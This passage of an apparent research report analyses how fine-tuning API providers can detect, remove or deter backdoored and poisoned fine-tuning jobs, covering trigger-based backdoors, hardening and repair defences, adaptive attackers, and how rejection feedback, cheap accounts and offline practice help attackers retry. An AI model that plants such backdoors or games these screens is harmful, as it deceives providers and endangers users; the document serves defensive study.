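The provider of a fine-tuning API has more information than the defender in Kaneko's theorem, because it holds the attacker's training examples and the resulting model. By the lemma, that model is an accurate classifier of triggers, as long as the provider can recognise the malicious behaviour when it appears. Several conclusions seem to follow for providers, though Kaneko didn't test any of them on a hosted service.

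The provider has the attacker's prompts and answers but no labels showing which prompts satisfy the secret rule. If the malicious answers are openly harmful, a classifier can supply those labels. Lamerton and Roger found that a language model reading samples of the training data could pick out poisoned examples, which encouraged extreme acts, but its precision fell as the share of clean data grew. Auditors who lacked the data and didn't know which politician the finished models favoured never detected the loyalty with five standard ways of questioning them, even when they knew the condition that activated it.

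When the answers look ordinary, the provider could be left with thousands of innocent-looking examples that contain many patterns, and an honest customer might want most of those patterns. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which no training example visibly contained the hidden trait, which was answering in German. A model trained only on the poisoned examples never showed the trait. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, the model showed it in 72% of replies to prompts with the trigger and in no replies to other prompts.

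They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples the task and the trigger always occur together, so nothing in them links the trait to the trigger rather than to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, which lets the model connect the trait to the trigger. Kaneko's lemma probably still applies, since the rule is easy to learn for anyone who knows which examples are poisoned. But a provider reading the file wouldn't know which ones are. If it trained a model only on a suspicious group of examples, it might wrongly conclude that the group was harmless, so it would have to test a model trained on the complete file.

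Kaneko extends the lemma to training on preferences, provided that the preference data can be computed efficiently from labelled examples of the rule. Reinforcement fine-tuning may give the provider more information, because the customer also uploads a grader. A grader that rewards misbehaviour only on triggers must have some way to recognise them. If the grader is a program, the provider could inspect it and might find the rule, although a customer could make the program hard to read.

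Kaneko's result is probably most useful after an incident. If a victim reports a single harmful reply from a model that has been in use for months, the provider learns what the malicious behaviour looks like and may then be able to label the whole training file. It would then have as many labelled examples as the attacker, and could reconstruct the rule, search past traffic for other triggers and check the customer's earlier jobs. The provider could tolerate some labelling errors. If 20% of the labels were wrong at random, the number of examples needed under the standard bound that Kaneko cites would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 2 × 0.2)², or about 2.8.

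## Can harmful changes be prevented or removed without being found?

A provider can sometimes remove harmful changes from a model without knowing whether it has any. Cryptographers have proved this for some simple mathematical functions, but the proofs are far from covering language models. Practical defences for language models can greatly reduce harmful output, sometimes with little measured loss of performance on the customer's task. However, most tests of these defences use openly harmful data and an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence.

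### Why removal need not wait for detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare cleaning a model to washing hands, which removes germs people can't see and does no harm if there are none. A defender who cleans every model doesn't need to know which ones have a backdoor, so even an undetectable backdoor may be removable.

The idea comes from a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, meaning it keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, and gets a random 15% of its calculations wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45%. If the user repeats this with new values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly right.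 Sabotaging the answer to one particular sum doesn't help an attacker, because the user almost never runs that sum directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues define what it would mean to clean a model in this way. The cleaning procedure can query a suspect model f, whose error rate is at most ε₀, and can draw correctly labelled examples. It must return a model g with an error rate of at most ε₁ that also satisfies

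TV(g, g_clean) ≤ a negligible amount.

Here g_clean is a model from a source that the defender chose without reference to f, such as an honest training run. TV is the total variation distance, which limits how well any test can tell the procedure's output from g_clean. The output is therefore practically the same as a model the attacker never touched, whatever the attacker hid in f. The procedure must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could discard f and train one.

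### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee has two conditions. First, the suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a number of labelled examples proportional to 1/ε₀². Second, the correct answers must follow a simple pattern of a known type, and the attacker must have no control over those answers. The defender has to assume that this second condition holds.

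Christiano and colleagues studied a game in which the trigger is chosen at random, but the guarantee from Goldwasser and colleagues holds even when the attacker chooses which input to corrupt.

One result applies when the answers are close to a linear function of n numbers. To get a clean answer for an input, the procedure picks two random points on a line through it, queries the model f at both, and extrapolates from the two answers. It repeats this and takes the median. Each point is chosen to look like an ordinary random input, so f probably answers both correctly even if the attacker corrupted everything near the original input. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the procedure needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

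However, extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor of up to 20n, where n is the number of numbers in each input. With 1,000 numbers, f must be accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs for the answer to be accurate to within 1 unit. In a refined version, the factor grows only as about n^0.9, but this version requires labelled examples and random noise that no attacker controls. For polynomials of degree d, the factor grows roughly as n^d.

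Another result covers functions of yes-or-no inputs that depend on a limited number of strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees. The procedure queries f to find out which patterns matter, then measures their strength from fresh data. Every sufficiently accurate f gives the same list of patterns, so nothing else the attacker put in f can affect the procedure's output. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that if the correct answers have no structure, cleaning a model by querying it is no more efficient than learning from scratch.

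Language models are far from meeting these conditions. Nobody knows a simple formula for the right reply to a prompt, or a way to work out that reply from the replies to a few random prompts, and real prompts aren't spread evenly over all possible inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether broader classes of real-world data have suitable structure.

Fine-tuning adds a difficulty because the customer supplies the data, which determines what counts as a correct answer. A procedure that treated a malicious customer's data as correct would preserve the harmful behaviour as part of the task. But the provider has a clean original model, which the defender in the theorem lacks. Giving the customer that original would remove every harmful change, but it would also remove everything the customer paid to have the model learn. The practical defences all try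 to remove the harmful changes while keeping the customer's other changes.

### Hardening the model before customer data arrives

A provider can train its model in advance so that later harmful training makes slow progress. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, do this by working on the harmful loss L, the average of −log p(y | x) over pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers. The loss is high in a model that refuses, and harmful training reduces it by following its slope downhill. Nguyen and colleagues look for weights where the loss is high but the slope is almost flat. They measure the steepness around weights θ as

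S(θ) = L(θ) − min L(φ), over all φ with ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ.

S is the largest reduction in harmful loss that a change of length ρ or less could achieve. The provider trains the model to keep S small while still giving safe answers.

One test of hardening used Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta, with 800 mathematics problems as the customer's task and 200 openly harmful examples. Without hardening, 23.9% of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmful after training, and it solved 10.9% of test problems. Hardening reduced harmful replies to 13.0%, still more than half the original rate, and raised the share of problems solved to 16.0%.

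Other measurements suggest that hardening can hurt a model's general performance. *Booster* is an earlier method that also limits how far a simulated harmful step reduces the harmful loss. In tests for *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a Booster model later tuned on everyday instructions scored 14.6% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 35.7% for a model without hardening. Guessing on MMLU gives about 25%, so part of the drop may come from answers in the wrong format, which would also be a problem for customers.

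Which defense looks safer also depends on the measure. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined Booster with Vaccine, which trains a model to stay safe when something disturbs its internal activity. The combination produced the least harmful text, but Booster alone refused more often, at 50%. They used only ten prompts and one run per version, so 50% means five refusals, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

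### Constraining the training run

The provider can also interfere with training itself. Nguyen and colleagues add a second defence that gives each example a score,

r = log [p(y | x) / p(refusal | x)],

where y is the customer's answer to prompt x. If the model finds a refusal much more likely than the customer's answer, r is low and the example has little influence on training. In the same mathematics test, this reduced harmful replies from 13.0% to 4.4%, with 13.8% of problems solved. More preparation before training, to make the refusals last, brought the figures to 1.2% and 15.1%. The complete method did worse on a set of everyday instructions, where 24.2% of replies to harmful requests were still harmful and the task score fell from 61.4% to 58.1%.

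Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, constrain what the model does with a few chosen prompts. Just before a language model picks a token, its last layer produces a list of numbers h, and the score of each possible token t is h · w_t, where w_t is a fixed list for that token. Lu and colleagues record h for a small set of dangerous requests in the original model, calling this record h₀. During the customer's training they minimise

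loss on the customer's data + λ × average of ‖h − h₀‖²,

where the average is over the dangerous requests and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If h equals h₀, every token has the same probability of starting the reply as it had in the original. If h differs a little, no token's score can change by more than ‖h − h₀‖ × ‖w_t‖. This ties the penalty directly to the model's output, but only for the first token of the reply and only on those requests. Protection elsewhere depends on the model treating other dangerous requests similarly.

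In their tests, it largely did. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, with openly harmful examples making up 10% of each file. They used eight anchor requests, none of which appeared in the attacker's data. On average, harmful replies fell from 70.7% to 5.7%, while the task score was almost unchanged at 78.2%. Even a single anchor request kept harmful replies below 10%.

Both papers used the same four kinds of task and compared their methods with three earlier ones, Vaccine, Booster and Lisa. Vaccine and Booster harden the model before fine-tuning. Lisa alternates between customer data and safety examples during fine-tuning and limits how far the weights move.

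| Defence | Harmful replies, Nguyen | Task score, Nguyen | Harmful replies, Lu | Task score, Lu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 62.6% | 70.7% | 78.1% |
| Vaccine | 40.9% | 60.0% | 62.5% | 73.3% |
| Lisa | 15.3% | 61.0% | 52.5% | 73.5% |
| Booster | 19.0% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 73.7% |
| Antibody | 7.0% | 63.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Safety Anchor | not tested | not tested | 5.7% | 78.2% |

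Booster removed almost half of the harmful replies in one paper and about an eighth in Lu's, where Lisa also did much worse. The two groups used different models and different shares of harmful data, so their results could both be right. But each group found that its own method did best, and a provider would have to repeat the comparison on its own model before relying on either.

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) penalises a different internal signal. Attention heads are components that set how much the model draws on each earlier token, and some concentrate heavily on a single token. The method penalises heads whose concentration is stronger with harmful answers than with refusals. Liu and colleagues report rates of harmful replies 5 to 11 percentage points lower than with six earlier training-stage defences, with similar task accuracy.

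### Repairing the model afterwards

After training, the provider knows exactly how every weight changed, so it can undo part of the change without knowing what the change does. If W₀ is the original model and Δ is the change, the simplest repair is to use

W₀ + cΔ, with c between 0 and 1.

Setting c to 0 removes everything and setting it to 1 removes nothing. Published methods are more selective. Nguyen and colleagues describe three. One blends the tuned model with the original, Safe LoRA keeps only the part of the change that lies in directions considered safe, and Antidote deletes weights it identifies as harmful. Neither their main comparison nor Lu's includes any of these methods, so it is unclear how repair compares with the other approaches.

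Safety examples can also repair a model. Guo and colleagues restored a weakened model's refusals with only ten examples, but a provider would also need to know how much of the customer's training the repair undid. The damage in that experiment was accidental, but a backdoored model might already refuse ordinary harmful requests, so more training to refuse them might change little.

Repairs that depend on test prompts have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods such as Antidote are limited by the sample data they use to decide what to remove. If none of the samples triggers a backdoor, the repair may leave it in place. To that extent, practical repair still depends on finding the problem, unlike the cleaning procedures in the proofs.

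### What a fixed attacker leaves unproved

Most of these papers assume that a fixed share of the customer's file is openly harmful and the rest is harmless. Lu's main tests use 10%, Nguyen's use 5% to 25%, and Akram and Liu make the same kind of assumption. The attacker in these papers doesn't know the defence and doesn't change the data after a failed attempt.

An upload screen would probably reject many of these files before training began, as OpenAI's did when Halawi and colleagues submitted openly harmful data. The defences could still help when a lenient screen lets a few harmful examples through, but the tests show little about how well they work against attackers who have learned to avoid the screen.

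Nguyen's weighting is especially vulnerable to this problem because it is in effect a pointwise check during training. It gives an example little weight only if the model is more likely to refuse it than to comply. In the attack that Davies and colleagues described, every example is harmless on its own, so there is no obvious reason for the weights to be low.

A low harmful score doesn't rule out a backdoor. The backdoored model that Qi and colleagues built in 2023 looked nearly as safe as the original unless the trigger was present. The main tests of Antibody and Safety Anchor use ordinary harmful requests, so they don't show whether either method would prevent such a backdoor.

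A few evaluations let the attacker vary the fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examined fifteen hardening methods and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes or trains only briefly. It tested six of the methods on four open-weight models against longer training, and in all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than it began. On one model, the six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The paper also describes an earlier study by Qi, Wei and colleagues in which changing the training data, or just the random seed, overturned the original conclusions about two defences.

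These results come from attackers who hold the weights, so they don't carry over completely to a fine-tuning API. The provider of an API decides how long training can last and can enforce a constraint throughout, which nobody can do once the weights are public. Some training-stage defences withstood longer training in their authors' own tests. Safety Anchor held for 50 passes through the data, and Antibody kept harmful replies below 10% for up to 100 passes. But the attackers in these tests didn't design their data to defeat the defence.

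*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* goes further than most by testing its hardening method, PATCHER, against four categories of adaptive attack, including changed training settings and changed training objectives. It also reports that PATCHER was harder to break by training for longer on the same harmful data. The provider of a fine-tuning API would normally set the training objective, so the more relevant test would use an attacker who controls only the data, knows the defence and gets several attempts.

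For accidental weakening, however, tests without an adaptive attacker are appropriate, and the results are encouraging but mixed. With harmless mathematics data, Antibody reduced harmful replies from 2.1% to 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues tried four earlier defences on the harmless database code that had raised a Llama model's attack success rate to 45%. With the best defence, DeepAlign, the rate still reached 25%.

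### Can a limit on change spare honest customers?

Customers pay for fine-tuning to change how a model behaves, so a defence that prevents all change makes the service worthless. One compromise is to limit how much the weights can change. This assumes that removing safeguards takes a bigger change than learning an ordinary task.

Lu and colleagues found that limiting how far fine-tuning can move a model's weights can fail to stop harmful training. In a stress test, they trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights within a distance of 1 from the original's. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful replies rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance went from 0.90 to 0.88. Honest training moved the weights by more than 2. A limit of 1.5 would have blocked the honest customer but not the attacker, and any limit loose enough to allow the honest training would also have allowed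 the attack. Limits on changes in the model's internal activity failed in the same way.

This is because distance doesn't measure direction. If g is the slope of the harmful loss, a small change Δ in the weights alters that loss by about g · Δ. A short change directly against g can therefore do a lot of damage, while a much longer one at right angles to g does almost none. A language model has billions of weights, so there are many directions to choose from.

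Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict direction instead of distance. They found that the changes which preserve refusals lie in relatively few directions, that learning a task often pushes against them, and that one safety example is enough to estimate the most important one. Their method removes the conflicting part of each training step. In the simplest case, with step u and a single safety direction s of length 1, it replaces u with

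u − (u · s)s whenever u · s < 0.

Zhang and colleagues report that protecting the directions that support refusal keeps nearly all of the original safety without hurting the customer's task, even when the data is harmful. But when Lu and colleagues confined harmful training to randomly chosen directions, harmful behaviour returned in every trial, which suggests that blocking a few known harmful directions is not enough. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because Lu's argument is about directions that cause harm, not those that support refusal. But Zhang's method would also fail if harmful training can succeed without changing the directions it protects. Lu's main comparison doesn't include Zhang's method.

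Many defences minimise a weighted sum of a safety loss and a task loss, so the provider has to choose the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task. A fairly wide range of settings worked for code, but only a narrow range worked for mathematics, and for some tasks the acceptable ranges barely overlapped. A single setting for all customers would leave some models unsafe or others poorly trained. The researchers also found that with more training, task accuracy generally kept improving while safety got worse, so limiting the number of training passes would sacrifice some accuracy.

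The measured loss in performance for customers varies widely between methods. In Lu's tests, the average task score fell by about 2 points with DeepAlign and by between 4 and 5 with Lisa, Vaccine and Booster. The strongest protection that Zloczower and colleagues found reduced performance much more. It kept one model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout the attack, but that model scored 0.425 on general ability before the attack began, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. Some other methods deliberately make a model lose its abilities if someone trains it on harmful data. An honest customer whose data looked harmful, such as one building a classifier for violent material, might get a broken model.

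The effect on legitimate customers may be larger than the small one Lu and Nguyen measured, because they tested film-review sentiment, news topics, mathematics and everyday instructions. These tasks seldom require a model to treat dangerous material differently, but the work of content moderators and people who teach computer security does. Safety Anchor is most likely to obstruct these customers because it holds the model's response to dangerous requests close to the original. A provider could estimate how many it would obstruct by running the defence on such customers' past jobs and comparing the results with the models they originally received.

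## What does an attacker learn from a rejected job, and what does another try cost?

If an auditor catches 56.2% of malicious jobs, as Egler's did, an attacker who can make three independent attempts has about an 82% chance of getting a model through. Retrying is hard only if the attacker loses something they can't easily replace with each rejection, such as a verified account. The attacker also learns something about the checks from a rejection, although they learn less from a bare yes or no than from the messages providers actually send.

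### What a provider reveals

A provider gives its customers several kinds of feedback, which are convenient to compare in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The verdict on a job is worth at most one bit. If a job passes with probability q, the verdict carries on average

−q log2(q) − (1 − q) log2(1 − q) bits.

A pass-or-fail result gives the attacker at most 0.99 bits of information on average when q, the chance of passing, is 0.438, as it is for Egler's auditor. At q = 0.01, the maximum is only 0.08 bits. An attacker whose jobs nearly always fail learns little from another failure, because they expected it.

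An attacker can learn more when the rejection states reasons. Microsoft's rejection messages cover four types of harm, and OpenAI's cover 13. If each category passed or failed independently with even odds, those messages would carry 4 and 13 bits. The real figures are lower, because related categories such as hate and threatening hate probably tend to fail together.

The Microsoft message that Ayala posted was more specific. It gave a count of 70 violent lines and had a field for the line numbers of samples. An attacker who knows which lines were flagged can start to work out what triggers the classifier. But this feedback covers only the screening of individual examples. In the attack that Davies and colleagues described, no single line is objectionable, so the attacker would learn from a list of objectionable lines only that the screen had missed the attack.

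An attacker can tell from the timing which check stopped a job. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer on OpenAI's forum posted the event log of a job that failed because of an internal error. The service validated the files within seven seconds and had a model ready after about 47 minutes. The customer could also see the name of the safety test that then failed. If automated checks take minutes and human reviews take days, an attacker could also tell from the timing that a person had reviewed a job.

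OpenAI also reports how well each saved version of the model predicts the customer's validation examples. Any customer needs these scores to tell whether the model has learned the data, but they reveal little about whether it will pass the safety checks. In 2025, researchers found that the training losses a service reports can give an attacker useful information.

Numerical safety scores would help an attacker much more than a list of failed categories, because the attacker could see whether a change to the data had brought the model closer to passing, even if it still failed. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) studied a similar problem, in which attackers repeatedly query a hosted image classifier until they find an altered picture that it mislabels. They found some evidence that defence is harder when the classifier returns confidence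 scores as well as labels.

An attacker learns the most from an accepted model. They can query it as many times as they are willing to pay for, check whether the harmful behaviour survived training, and keep the dataset as one known to pass. The provider can monitor those queries, though, so an attacker who tests the behaviour openly may lose the account.

### The arithmetic of another try

If each try passes with probability q and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries passes is

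1 − (1 − q)^k.

With q = 0.438, this is 68% for two tries, 82% for three and 94% for five.

To get the expected cost, let c be the price of a try, L the attacker's loss from a rejection and S the expected spending until the first success. The attacker pays c for the first try. With probability 1 − q it fails, and the attacker loses L and is back where they started. So S = c + (1 − q)(L + S), which gives

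S = c/q + L(1 − q)/q.

The table uses c = $100 and L = $1,000 as illustrative values.

| Chance that a try passes | Chance of success within three tries | Average number of rejections | Expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.8% | 82% | 1.3 | about $1,500 |
| 10% | 27% | 9 | $10,000 |
| 1% | 3% | 99 | $109,000 |

Most of this spending comes from the losses on rejection, not the price of the jobs. Whether it deters anyone depends on what a working model is worth to them. If an attacker values it at V, trying is a bad bet when

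L > (qV − c)/(1 − q).

For V = $10,000, a provider with Egler's detector would have to make each rejection cost the attacker more than about $7,600. With a detector that caught 90% of attempts, $1,000 would be enough. With one that caught 99%, the attacker would just break even if rejections cost nothing, so any loss would deter them. Better detection can therefore partly substitute for bigger losses, and vice versa.

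The formula describes a single persistent attacker. If 100 different people each make one attempt with a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Deterring retries does not lower that chance unless the prospect of losing L also deters first attempts.

The formula also assumes the attacker pays for failed jobs, but Microsoft waives the charge if the data fails screening or the finished model fails its safety evaluation. The attacker then pays c only once, for the job that passes, and expected spending falls to c + L(1 − q)/q. If a rejection has no other consequence, expected spending is $100 whether q is 43.8% or 1%. The attacker would still spend time, but at 47 minutes per try, the length of the job in the forum log, 100 tries would take just over three days.

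Charging for failed jobs would be hard on honest customers, who may not know why their data failed. It would also add little to the attacker's costs at the usual price of a job.

### What jobs and accounts actually cost

The assumed $100 per job is close to the average in Egler's study, although very small jobs can cost far less. The $1,000 loss is more doubtful because it depends on how easily an attacker can replace an account.

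An account that requires only a phone number is very cheap to replace. The Jerusalem Post describes a study in *Science* that collected a year of prices from four services selling text-message verification. A throwaway phone number typically cost less than 30 US cents. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index that tracks such prices daily for more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, gives 8 cents as the lowest price for a social media account.

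These prices show how little a phone check adds, though they aren't for accounts that can fine-tune a model. With L = $0.30, expected spending at q = 0.438 falls from about $1,500 to $229, and nearly all of that $229 is for the jobs themselves. If the provider also refunds failed jobs, even an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try expects to spend only about $130.

Proof of identity is harder to replace. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for a physical government identity document, a selfie, or official business records that it can check against registers. One person may verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access for anyone who tries to verify more. The rule was looser in April 2025, when Singh reported in Business Standard that one identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days.

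If an attacker lost a verified organisation with every rejection, a person with one document would have had about four tries a year under the older rule. With a chance of success per try of q = 0.438, they would have had a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Under the newer rule, they get one try and a 43.8% chance. At q = 0.01, the chances are 4% under the older rule and 1% under the newer one. An attacker can get around either rule with other people's documents, so the value of the check depends on how much a usable stolen or borrowed identity costs. OpenAI also requires verification only for some products and models, and people who fail it keep the access they already have.

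OpenAI's decision to close fine-tuning to new users has probably raised L more than any identity check has. An attacker who loses an account can't sign up for another, and would have to take over or buy an existing customer's account. But OpenAI is winding the service down, and a provider that wants new customers couldn't do the same.

### When one try affects the next

The 82% figure assumes that each try is independent. This is reasonable if the verdict depends on luck in the auditor's investigation, which seems to have caused much of the error in Egler's study, but not if it depends mainly on the attack. Suppose 43.8% of attack designs always pass and the rest always fail. The detector still catches 56.2% of designs, but resubmitting a rejected design never works. An attacker would have to pick an unrelated design each time to have an 82% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

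A provider can make passing depend somewhat less on luck by auditing each job several times, or by reusing its verdict when an identical file is submitted. Providers also change their checks, so the chance of passing can change even if the attacker does nothing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, someone replied to the customer whose dataset had stopped passing that they should wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job, but that new jobs should work.

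Learning raises q from one try to the next. If an attacker starts with a 10% chance and doubles it after each rejection, the chance of success within four tries is

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 91%.

Without learning, it would be 34%. Nobody knows how fast a real attacker would learn, and doubling each time is probably faster than an attacker could manage if told only whether each job was accepted. But the example shows that a detection failure rate that is low on first attempts may not stay low as attackers retry.

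A provider that remembers rejected jobs can instead lower q. If q starts at 43.8% and halves after every rejection, because the provider examines similar jobs and jobs from linked accounts more closely, the attacker has a 61% chance of succeeding within three tries. Their chance of ever succeeding stays below about 65% however many times they try, whereas with a constant q it would approach 100%.

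### How well does memory work?

The best evidence on defences that remember earlier queries comes from image classifiers. An attacker trying to fool a classifier typically sends it thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. Chen and colleagues built a detector that converts each picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists, and stores the lists for each account. When a new picture arrives, the detector measures the average distance between its list and the 50 closest lists stored for that account. If the average is below a set threshold, the provider closes the account. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

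They counted the accounts an attacker would use up. One standard attack set off the detector 288 times on average before it succeeded, and another set it off more than 6,000 times. They then designed attacks to evade the detector, and the best of these succeeded 76% of the time but still used up about 97 accounts. Those accounts would cost $29 at 30 cents each or $97,000 at $1,000 each, so even a good detector relies on accounts being expensive.

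Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker with one account who somehow knew when the detector was about to react. If the detector stored the last 10,000 pictures, this attacker could send enough unrelated pictures to push the suspicious ones out of storage. Sending them would have raised the cost of fooling the classifier once from about $20 to about $1,500 at the prices of the time. Storing the records would have cost the provider well under a cent per user each month.

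*Blacklight (2020)* points out two weaknesses in Chen's detector. The detector clears its memory after each detection, so it catches only a small share of the queries in an attack, and a persistent attacker can spread the queries over several accounts. Blacklight instead compares fingerprints of queries from all accounts and rejects suspicious queries without banning anyone. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks (2023)* reports that Blacklight cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

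That result didn't hold up against adaptive attackers (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, 2023). *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that an adaptive attacker can keep each query just different enough from earlier ones to stay under a similarity threshold. Comparing queries in pairs also produces false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical for innocent reasons.

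An attack on an image classifier needs hundreds or thousands of queries, which gives a detector many chances to catch it. A fine-tuning attacker needs only 2.3 jobs on average to get one past Egler's auditor, and 43.8% of the time the first job passes, so there is no earlier rejection to remember. Remembering rejections becomes useful only once the first check is good enough to force many tries.

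The other difference is that honest customers are supposed to resubmit. OpenAI and Microsoft both tell customers whose jobs fail to change the data and try again, so an honest customer would normally send a file that closely resembles the rejected one. If everyone flagged in the earlier example of 10,000 jobs resubmitted a revised file, only about 5% of the resubmissions would be malicious. The provider could run the ten-agent audit on all 106 resubmissions, which would cost a little over $1,000 at roughly $1 per agent.

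Looking for similar files across accounts should be more revealing, since an honest customer has little reason to move a rejected file to a new account. Some matches would still be innocent, as when consultants prepare similar files for several clients or researchers use the same public dataset. The provider would also have to keep some record of rejected data, but perhaps not the data itself, since Chen's detector keeps only the 256 numbers, not the picture.

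### Practice that costs no rejections

Account bans and records of suspicious files work only against attempts the provider can see. An attacker can also practise on their own machine by training an open-weight model and testing it with their own copy of a similar check. They submit a job to the provider only after the practice version works.

Egler and colleagues released the code for their auditor, as researchers generally should. Because each audit is cheap, an attacker could use the code to practise against something close to the published defence for little more than the cost of computing. If practice raised q from 43.8% to 90%, expected spending on the real service would fall from about $1,500 to about $220. Practice is worth more when the provider's defence is better. An attacker who started at 1% would save more than $107,000 by getting to 43.8%.

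Practicing on a copy helps an attacker more when the copy closely resembles the provider's system. The provider's model differs from any open one, and a provider can keep its instructions, thresholds and some of its tests secret. Such differences already frustrate honest customers. Another forum post, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, describes files that pass OpenAI's public moderation tool but fail its fine-tuning screen. The same gap would mislead an attacker who rehearsed with the public tool.

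Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their detector couldn't catch attacks prepared offline, so they combined it with a classifier trained to resist pictures that had fooled other models. This cut the success rate of one type of offline attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. A fine-tuning provider would face a similar trade-off if it hardened its model in advance against attacks that work on open models.

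### What other countermeasures cost honest customers

Vaguer rejection messages are the easiest countermeasure for the provider, and OpenAI's customers have described receiving them. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic who studied political discourse reports that the service rejected a file containing crude language and political debate. The message said, without identifying any line, that the file either had too many examples that broke the rules or was an attempt to produce forbidden outputs. OpenAI's support team advised removing the offending material, but the academic needed the full dataset to compare results with earlier ones. Another customer removed the 17 of 900 examples that the public moderation tool had flagged, and the service still rejected the rest.

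Several people in the thread resorted to trial and error, including one who cut the file into pieces and submitted each in turn. If a single line in a file of 1,000 is at fault, finding it by repeatedly halving the file takes about ten jobs, all of which an error message with the line number would make unnecessary. Vague messages therefore lead honest customers to send long series of slightly altered files, which is the pattern a provider that tracks past submissions would look for. Vague messages also don't stop an attacker who gets through by luck, since the figure of 82% for three tries already assumes that the attacker learns nothing.

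A sensible compromise might be to explain why a job failed the ordinary content checks, since this reveals little about subtle attacks, and to say less about why it failed the job-level audit. An honest customer whose training has accidentally weakened the model would still learn which categories to repair. A customer wrongly flagged by the audit would need a person to appeal to, but the posters in the forum thread waited weeks for replies from OpenAI.

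Delaying decisions slows learning. If every verdict took a week, an attacker would need 2.3 weeks on average at q = 0.438, but nearly two years at q = 0.01. An honest company that needed five versions to get its model right would wait five weeks. OpenAI tells customers in its guide that the best way to fine-tune is to keep iterating, and a weekly cycle would make the service much less attractive.

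A provider could also delay only the ban. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker could learn up to about 5.6 bits about their detector from exactly when it closed an account. Closing accounts only when the query count reached the next power of two would limit this to 4.4 bits. But the attacker could keep querying until then, so they might need only half as many accounts. On a fine-tuning service, a delayed ban would be worse if it left a harmful model in use, so the provider would have to withhold the model until the ban.

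Limiting how many jobs an account can submit helps only when each job is unlikely to pass. If each job has a 1% chance of passing (q = 0.01), an attacker who submits two a month has a 21% chance of success within a year, compared with 70% for ten a month. At q = 0.438, even two jobs give a 68% chance in the first month. Attackers can also submit more jobs by opening more accounts, while an honest customer usually has just one.

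Automatic bans are the harshest measure for honest customers. With a false positive rate of 1%, a customer who submits 20 jobs a year has an 18% chance of being banned that year. Banning only after a second flag reduces this to 1.7%, but it gives an attacker a second try, which raises their chance of success from 43.8% to 68%. Both figures for the honest customer assume that false alarms are independent, but the auditor probably flags the same kinds of customer repeatedly.

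A fairer option would be a deposit that the customer forfeits only after a human reviewer confirms an attack. Suppose the deposit is $1,000 and the reviewers, as in the earlier example, confirm 90% of the malicious jobs they see and clear 95% of the innocent ones. An honest customer would lose an average of 1% × 5% × $1,000, or 50 cents, per job, while an attacker would expect to lose about $1,020 before succeeding. But a small research group might find it hard to tie up $1,000, and the few customers who forfeited the deposit unfairly would lose all of it. The deposit also wouldn't deter an attacker who paid with a stolen card.

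An honest customer who fails an identity check may have no way to correct the mistake, whereas an attacker with several borrowed identities can use the next one. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that the verification system kept rejecting valid government documents, apparently because the customer's face had changed in 12 years. The customer also sent company records to the support team several times and got either no answer or a standard reply. This is only the customer's account, but OpenAI confirms that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it doesn't give details of particular decisions.

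## Do several imperfect defences add up to a strong one?

A layered defence puts several safeguards in sequence, so that each can stop attacks the others miss. It is much stronger than any single layer if the layers fail on different attacks, but barely stronger if one trick gets past all of them. Layers have made attacks on live systems slow and expensive, but they have done worse against skilled attackers who could work on defeating one layer at a time.

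### The case for layers

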